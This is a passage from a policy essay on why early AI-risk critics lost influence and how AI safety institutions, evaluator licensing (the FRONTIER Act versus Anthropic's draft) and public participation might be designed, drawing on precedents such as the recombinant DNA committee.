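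A second group of early alarmists warned about harms, such as discrimination and surveillance, from systems already in use. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published a test of three commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. The programs misclassified up to 34.7 percent of darker-skinned women, but no more than 0.8 percent of lighter-skinned men. Gebru joined Google that year, and she and Margaret Mitchell led a team there on ethical AI.

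Gebru left Google in December 2020 after a dispute over a paper about the risks of large language models, including their energy use and the biases they absorb from text. Managers told her to withdraw the paper or remove the Google employees' names. She replied with conditions, including that Google tell her who had reviewed the paper and what they had said. She wrote that if the company refused, she would finish her work and agree on a date to leave. She also emailed an internal group to complain about how Google treated women and minorities. A vice president then wrote that Google accepted her resignation, effective immediately, and cited her email to the group as a reason not to wait.

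Gebru says that Google fired her. Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, told staff that she had resigned. He also said that her team had submitted the paper only a day before its deadline and that the paper ignored recent work on saving energy and reducing bias. Her colleagues answered that reviewers often approved papers at short notice. The two sides largely agree on the sequence of emails. Gebru had offered to leave if Google refused her conditions, and Google ended her employment immediately instead of agreeing on a date with her. "Resigned" is therefore misleading, even though she first raised the possibility of leaving.

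More than 2,000 Google employees signed a protest. In February 2021 Google also fired Mitchell, saying she had copied confidential documents out of the company. That December Gebru founded the independent Distributed AI Research Institute.

Gebru comes closer to being sidelined than Yudkowsky. She held a post at Google, and someone there decided on a known date to end it. The link to her warning is less direct, because Mitchell had started the team before Gebru arrived. The decision also kept her out of only one company, and some ethics researchers gained authority elsewhere. Meredith Whittaker, who left Google in 2019 after helping to lead employee protests, became an AI adviser to the chair of the Federal Trade Commission in 2021. Campos and Schiff write that the ethics movement has had unusual success with policymakers, and that government documents on AI overwhelmingly include large sections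 on ethics.

The new safety institutes adopted less of the ethics researchers' agenda. In Abbott's terms, people worried about extinction and people worried about discrimination were competing to define what was dangerous about AI. The ethics group lost part of that contest when Britain removed bias from its institute's focus. Ethics researchers have also attacked the other group's premises. In a 2024 paper, Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres traced the pursuit of AGI to ideologies, including effective altruism, that they linked to eugenics.

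### Pushed aside, diluted or too powerful

Someone who thinks the founders were right can make a fair case that the institutions pushed them aside. Oxford closed Bostrom's institute. MIRI gave up most of its research, and a more hopeful generation took over the grants, the company teams and the government posts. Both government institutes then dropped the word "safety" from their names. But in few of these events did anyone turn the founders away. MIRI changed course itself, and its main critic among the funders kept funding it. Yudkowsky lost influence mainly because people who had read him disagreed about how hard the problem was. It is harder to tell whether they disagreed because of the evidence or because his view left nothing for a company safety team to do.

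On another reading, the field absorbed the founders and diluted their ideas. RLHF began as research on controlling AI and became a standard step in making chatbots. Many engineers who now accept that alignment is a real problem don't think it threatens humanity. Field reports that Hinton and Christiano regard RLHF as a temporary fix, because it trains a system to give answers people like and not necessarily to pursue the goals people intended. But the original worry has survived among some powerful people. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Their companies went on building more capable systems, so their actions support the dilution argument more than their statements do.

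Critics in government and industry say a small group has gained too much influence. In October 2023 Politico reported that a nonprofit with money from Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of AI advisers in congressional offices and federal agencies. That December, leaders of the House science committee from both parties wrote to NIST about its plans for the U.S. AI Safety Institute, complaining that much AI safety research was self-referential and lacked outside review. The investor Marc Andreessen argued that sincere believers in AI's dangers were lending legitimacy to companies that wanted regulation to keep out competitors. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering."

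Transformer documents the kind of close ties these critics have in mind. METR, which tests companies' models, hired people from those companies and from Coefficient Giving. When Christiano was at CAISI, his wife was a senior AI adviser at Coefficient Giving. Researchers in this circle often publish on their own forum, LessWrong, instead of in journals, and many live and work in a few neighborhoods of London and the San Francisco Bay Area. Transformer's sources said people generally handled conflicts of interest in good faith. It also quotes a team of researchers who feared that a close-knit group worried about AI would read too much into signs of scheming by models, as ape-language researchers had done with their animals' behavior 50 years earlier.

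These ties establish access but not necessarily control. The best test of control came in November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid. Two of the four directors who voted him out, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had links to effective altruism, and Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and Microsoft offered to hire them. Altman was back within five days, and Toner and McCauley left the board. The directors had the legal power to remove a chief executive but couldn't make the removal last against opposition from the employees and the main investor. Sacks's charge against Anthropic is also hard to reconcile with Burns losing the government job because he had worked there.

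The critics have a stronger case about research priorities. When one foundation supplies so much of the outside money, a topic it dislikes may never get a fair chance, and young researchers have reason to study what it will fund. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, calls the recent enthusiasm for one branch of interpretability "misguided" and attributes it to Anthropic's leaders and allied grantmakers.

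The response to Christiano's appeal for a pause on algorithm research may soon provide better evidence of how much influence people like him have over AI companies. He sits on the board of one leading AI company, and former colleagues of his founded another. If neither slows down, it will be hard to argue that such people control the industry.

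## What each explanation implies for who should shape AI safety institutions

Each explanation of why early alarmists lose influence suggests a different way to set up AI safety institutions, and some of these suggestions conflict. For example, someone who blames industry money would keep companies away from the people who check their models, while someone who blames weak government support would accept almost any ally who could help pass a law.

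### Six kinds of advice

If established researchers push critics out to protect their funding, critics need money that the industry doesn't control. Congress could charge AI companies a fee and let a separate body distribute it, so that no company could end a critic's grant. Relying on a single foundation such as Coefficient Giving is also risky, so the money should come from several sources. The nanotechnology dispute suggests spending some of the money on specific tests of disputed claims.

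If insiders keep control by narrowing the question, someone other than the developers should decide which dangers an institution studies. Baltimore ruled out weapons and human genetic engineering on the first morning at Asilomar, and the NIH committee worked within similar limits for years. AI companies are also quick to propose an agenda. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes how one frontier developer (a builder of the most capable models) published a full framework for federal law the day after a White House executive order on AI. Congress can't ignore such companies, because they know their models best, but they could testify without choosing the questions, as Harvard's biologists did in Cambridge.

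The IPCC's origins suggest involving governments early, since the small expert panel before it had little influence. But governments can withdraw their support, as has happened to the American AI center since 2025. A fixed term for the director, several years of guaranteed funding, and support from more than one government would help, although the IPCC's budget deadlock shows that many members can block one another.

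If consensus procedures filter out alarming estimates, a panel should publish the estimates most members rejected, with their reasons. This adds a few pages to the report and can work quickly, as Andrew Lewis's minority report did at Asilomar. Members might exaggerate to get noticed, but printing everyone's past estimates beside the new ones would discourage that.

People who think the alarmists were wrong, or alienated the scientists they needed, would tell them to do technical work before seeking publicity, as Amodei and Christiano did with *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. But that takes time, and if Christiano is right about the next three years, a student who starts a doctorate now to be taken seriously might not finish soon enough.

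Finally, if there is no general pattern, there is nothing to correct, and institutions should appoint the best people they can find. This is better advice than it sounds, because every other remedy has drawbacks. Institutions should still record whom they considered, invited and refused, because otherwise nobody will be able to tell in ten years whether there was a pattern.

### Four facts that would decide between them

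Doing technical work first makes sense if researchers can test the danger before it arrives. Rowe and Martin could feed tumor virus DNA to mice, but nobody can safely stage an AI takeover. Waiting to see whether the forecasts come true is also a poor test. Suppose a government thinks two estimates of the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over three years are equally likely to be right: Christiano's 15 percent and a skeptic's 1 percent. Christiano's estimate implies an 85 percent chance that the three years pass safely, and the skeptic's implies a 99 percent chance. If they do pass safely, the government's confidence in Christiano's estimate should fall only from 50 percent to 0.85 / (0.85 + 0.99), or about 46 percent.

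Before each new model is released, critics and company staff could write down which dangerous behaviors they expect and how often, then compare their predictions with the test results. If failures in today's models reliably predict failures in later ones, ordinary testing can give enough warning, and it matters less who raised the alarm. Otherwise, an institution has to rely on judgment and should hear from people who disagree.

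The explanations also differ on whether professional staff stay concerned about the risks their jobs were created to address. If they do, an institution can manage without its founders. The size of a safety team is weak evidence of this, since a team can grow while working on making products more pleasant to use. Decisions that go against the employer's interests, such as delaying a release or publishing an unflattering result, are better evidence. Researchers could also survey safety staff every year and compare those who joined before the large grants and salaries arrived with those who joined afterward.

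Founders may also know things that their successors don't. Rowland and Molina did, but the National Academy panel learned what they knew from their research without giving either man a seat. To test whether this is true of AI's founders, someone could give Yudkowsky, company researchers and independent academics the same forecasting questions about future systems, each with a set date. If Yudkowsky did clearly better, leaving him out would waste a skill that other people lack. Otherwise, officials could get what they need from his books.

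It is also unclear whether critics inside an institution change what it does. Christiano's seat on OpenAI's safety committee is one test. If he argues for delaying a release that management wants, and the committee delays it, he has had an effect. A record of votes would miss some of his influence, because managers may drop a plan they expect the committee to reject. It could also exaggerate his influence if the other members would have voted the same way without him. Comparing the same committee before and after critics join avoids part of this problem, and the United States has one good example.

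### The 1978 reform of the recombinant DNA committee

LeRoy Walters, in his foreword to Fredrickson's memoir, says Joseph Califano, the secretary of health, education and welfare, gently prodded Fredrickson to widen the NIH committee. In late 1978, Fredrickson expanded it to 25 members. The new members included Sheldon Krimsky, the critics' ally on the Cambridge review board. Ray Thornton, a former congressman, later became chair. Scientists still held most seats, so the public members could change a result only when the scientists disagreed among themselves.

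The reform had little visible effect on the main question of those years, which was how fast to relax the rules. Maxine Singer complained in early 1979 that the NIH was moving too slowly and that the committee was coming to resemble a "ponderous" regulatory agency. But the NIH relaxed the rules rapidly in the early 1980s. The public members may have tried to stop this and lost, or they may have been convinced by the same evidence about weakened bacteria that convinced the biologists. Walters doesn't say how they voted, but the committee's records are public, so a historian could compare their votes with the scientists'.

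The reform may have had more effect on which subjects the committee took up. In 1980 Martin Cline, of the University of California, Los Angeles, treated two patients with recombinant DNA without authorization, and in 1982 a presidential commission suggested that a revised committee might oversee such work. Within ten years of Asilomar, the committee had gradually agreed to review experiments that put genes into patients, a subject the conference had refused to discuss. Walters chaired the working group that wrote the committee's guidelines for judging these experiments, and the first authorized one took place in 1990.

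Walters was proud of this work and may overrate it. Cline and the presidential commission had also made the issue unavoidable anyway. Still, the case better supports adding outsiders to broaden an agenda than adding them to win votes.

Like AI evaluators, the committee also had to handle companies' confidential information. Companies such as Genentech voluntarily sent it their plans for large-scale production, and members had to decide whether to meet in closed session to protect trade secrets. Public members can object in a closed session, but they can't tell the public their reasons.

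### The dispute over licensing AI evaluators

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists two more sponsors from each party. On October 16 Politico published a confidential draft of a rival bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), safety advocates said the draft was weaker and would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and Anthropic promised within days to rewrite part of it.

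Under both texts, outside evaluators would check leading companies' models for catastrophic risks. The table draws on the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), Stanciuc's article, and Hashim's comparison in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026).

| | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Anthropic's draft, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may evaluate the largest developers | Organizations with a Commerce Department license that have shown independence from the AI industry | Organizations that register with Commerce and certify themselves |
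| Who sets standards for evaluators | Commerce, with advice from expert panels on licenses | Nobody, because Commerce may not set them |
| Who picks the evaluator | The developer | The developer |
| Who can block a model | The commerce secretary, by emergency order | A federal court, if Commerce persuades it |
| Harm that counts as catastrophic | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | The same figures |

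Charlie Bullock, of the legal research group LawAI, argued that without licenses, evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point." Licensing would only partly solve this, since a developer could still choose the most lenient license holder. But under the FRONTIER Act, an evaluator could lose its license if a model it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. However, the act would make license holders immune from most lawsuits, which would remove another reason to be careful.

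Critics also objected to the rules for blocking a model. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, said the draft made him "viscerally angry." He noted that the court would have to consider how an order would harm the developer and its users, but would not be required to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a reply from Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs. Cimino said that congressional offices had wanted to see Anthropic's published ideas as a bill, and that the draft left out some of what the company wanted. He thought courts should act quickly in an emergency but guard against abuse of the power to halt a model. The draft took its thresholds from California law. He promised to clarify that states could still set standards for evaluators, which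 might bring back a kind of licensing.

The fear of abuse is reasonable, because the administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic and the FRONTIER Act would let a single cabinet secretary suspend a company's model. The ban on federal standards is harder to defend. Anthropic itself wrote, when it endorsed California's frontier AI law, SB 53, that regulators should be able to update rules as the technology changes. Hashim does credit the draft with better provisions than the FRONTIER Act's on company security, models that escape control, and AI that automates AI research.

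Under the FRONTIER Act, Commerce officials and the evaluators they license would gain the most standing. A new under secretary for AI security, appointed by the commerce secretary, would decide which evaluators count as independent. The under secretary could be strict enough to refuse METR a license because it hires people from the companies it tests, or could license friends of the administration for political reasons. The Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, would have to report each year on evaluators' independence, providing some oversight from outside Commerce.

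Anthropic's draft would give more standing to judges and to the evaluators developers prefer. A group as alarmed as Yudkowsky's institute could register as soon as anyone else, but no developer would have to hire it. Neither the draft nor the FRONTIER Act reserves a place for early alarmists or the public. The Act's expert panels could include them, but the under secretary would choose the members.

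One reasonable argument for open registration, whether or not Anthropic had it in mind, is that a license gives one group what Abbott calls jurisdiction before anyone knows which methods of testing AI work best. A licensing office could favor the methods it already understands, as a board of structural engineers might ignore a metallurgist such as Ruiz. The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this by letting Commerce revoke a license when an evaluator's methods become obsolete.

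Companies have not all taken the same side on the FRONTIER Act. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported industry objections to the "aggressive auditing regime" in an earlier version. OpenAI later endorsed the measure, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

The dispute supports the warning about letting developers set the agenda, because a company founded by worried researchers proposed weaker rules than two members of Congress had. But the company didn't get its way. On December 1 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was again asking Congress to regulate AI, and Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, described a "chilly reception" for his proposals outside Anthropic. Six days later Amodei said he hadn't read the October draft and that his team had gone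 beyond its task, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026). If that is true, Anthropic's professional staff had departed from the founder's intentions, much as Weber would predict, though Amodei also had an obvious reason to distance himself from an unpopular document.

### Should early alarmists have reserved seats?

Some people notice a danger first because they understand the technology unusually well, and others because they worry about everything, so being early doesn't make someone an expert. A rule that reserved seats for early alarmists would also need someone to decide who was early, and about what. Yudkowsky and Gebru, for example, could both claim a seat for warnings about very different harms.

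Founders can entrench themselves too. Someone with a permanent seat can favor allies and resist newcomers who have better methods, and colleagues may hesitate to contradict the person who started the field. A reserved seat also might not preserve the original warning, because founders can change their minds. Within about six years, some of Asilomar's organizers wanted to abolish the NIH committee. Eric Drexler, who had warned about gray goo, was telling people by 2004 to worry about other things.

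A less demanding option would be to give critics a right to a written answer. Anyone who had published a detailed warning could submit questions, and the institution would have to reply in public. Critics would have no vote, but they would be harder to ignore. This right would have suited Drexler, who twice asked Smalley for an independent review and got no response.

The argument for giving the public seats in AI safety institutions is that its members bear the risk whether or not they understand the technology, and that deciding how much risk to accept is not a technical question. *CRISPR Democracy* (Hurlbut, Saha and Jasanoff, 2015) called for inclusive deliberation about gene editing, and the Cambridge review board showed that such deliberation can produce sensible rules.

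The FRONTIER Act defines adequate protection as enough to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and has a licensed evaluator assess whether a company meets that standard. Capron told the biologists at Asilomar that this kind of judgment was a social decision, but the act would give it to an organization that the developer hires. Congress could instead let evaluators estimate the risk and ask a board with public members to judge whether it is acceptable.

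Giving the public seats would not necessarily help the people who fear extinction from AI. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* cites a poll in which every demographic group ranked existential risk last among its worries about AI. Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, fears that a popular movement would drop that risk for causes that draw crowds, such as stopping data centers, and would damage experts' credibility. Alex McCoy, of the advocacy group Humans First, answers that Congress will respond to whichever organized groups show up, so a safety movement that avoids politics will be left out.

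McCoy is probably right about Congress, but a citizens' board differs from a movement because its members would hear evidence for weeks before deciding anything. Nobody knows whether that would change how they rank the risks. A government could find out cheaply by recruiting a board like the one in Cambridge, giving it a few months with experts on both sides, and asking its members to rank the risks before and after.

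### When the developers employ the alarmists

In AI, critics and developers are often the same people, but most of the earlier remedies assume they aren't. Daniel Filan, a researcher at METR, compared the situation to people very worried about climate change having founded the three biggest oil companies. He thought an observer of such an industry might suspect that something had gone wrong.

The closest precedent is recombinant DNA, where Berg and his colleagues warned about their own experiments. Berg worked at a university and could cancel an experiment without asking investors, whereas a safety researcher at an AI company usually can't stop a training run. Fredrickson reports that Pollack ended his 1971 course by objecting to anyone doing the first, messiest experiments in secret. Some of the most important AI research now happens inside companies, where only employees can see it.

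This makes the advice harder to follow. A rule that kept everyone with industry ties off an institution's board would exclude many of the people who are most worried and best informed. Admitting them freely would give the companies influence through people who may own their stock. Waiting periods, share sales and published lists of past employers would reduce the conflict of interest but not remove it. Some people would rather the employees quit. A headline Hashim links to gives Bengio's October advice as "If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies." If they all followed it, outside institutions would gain experienced staff, but the companies would lose the people most likely to object to a dangerous decision.

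Employees who stay need a way to warn someone outside. Under the FRONTIER Act, any member of the public, presumably including an employee acting alone, could confidentially report a serious safety incident to the Commerce Department. But the under secretary would have to review every report from a developer and could choose whether to review one from the public. Congress could fix that by changing "may" to "shall" for public reports.
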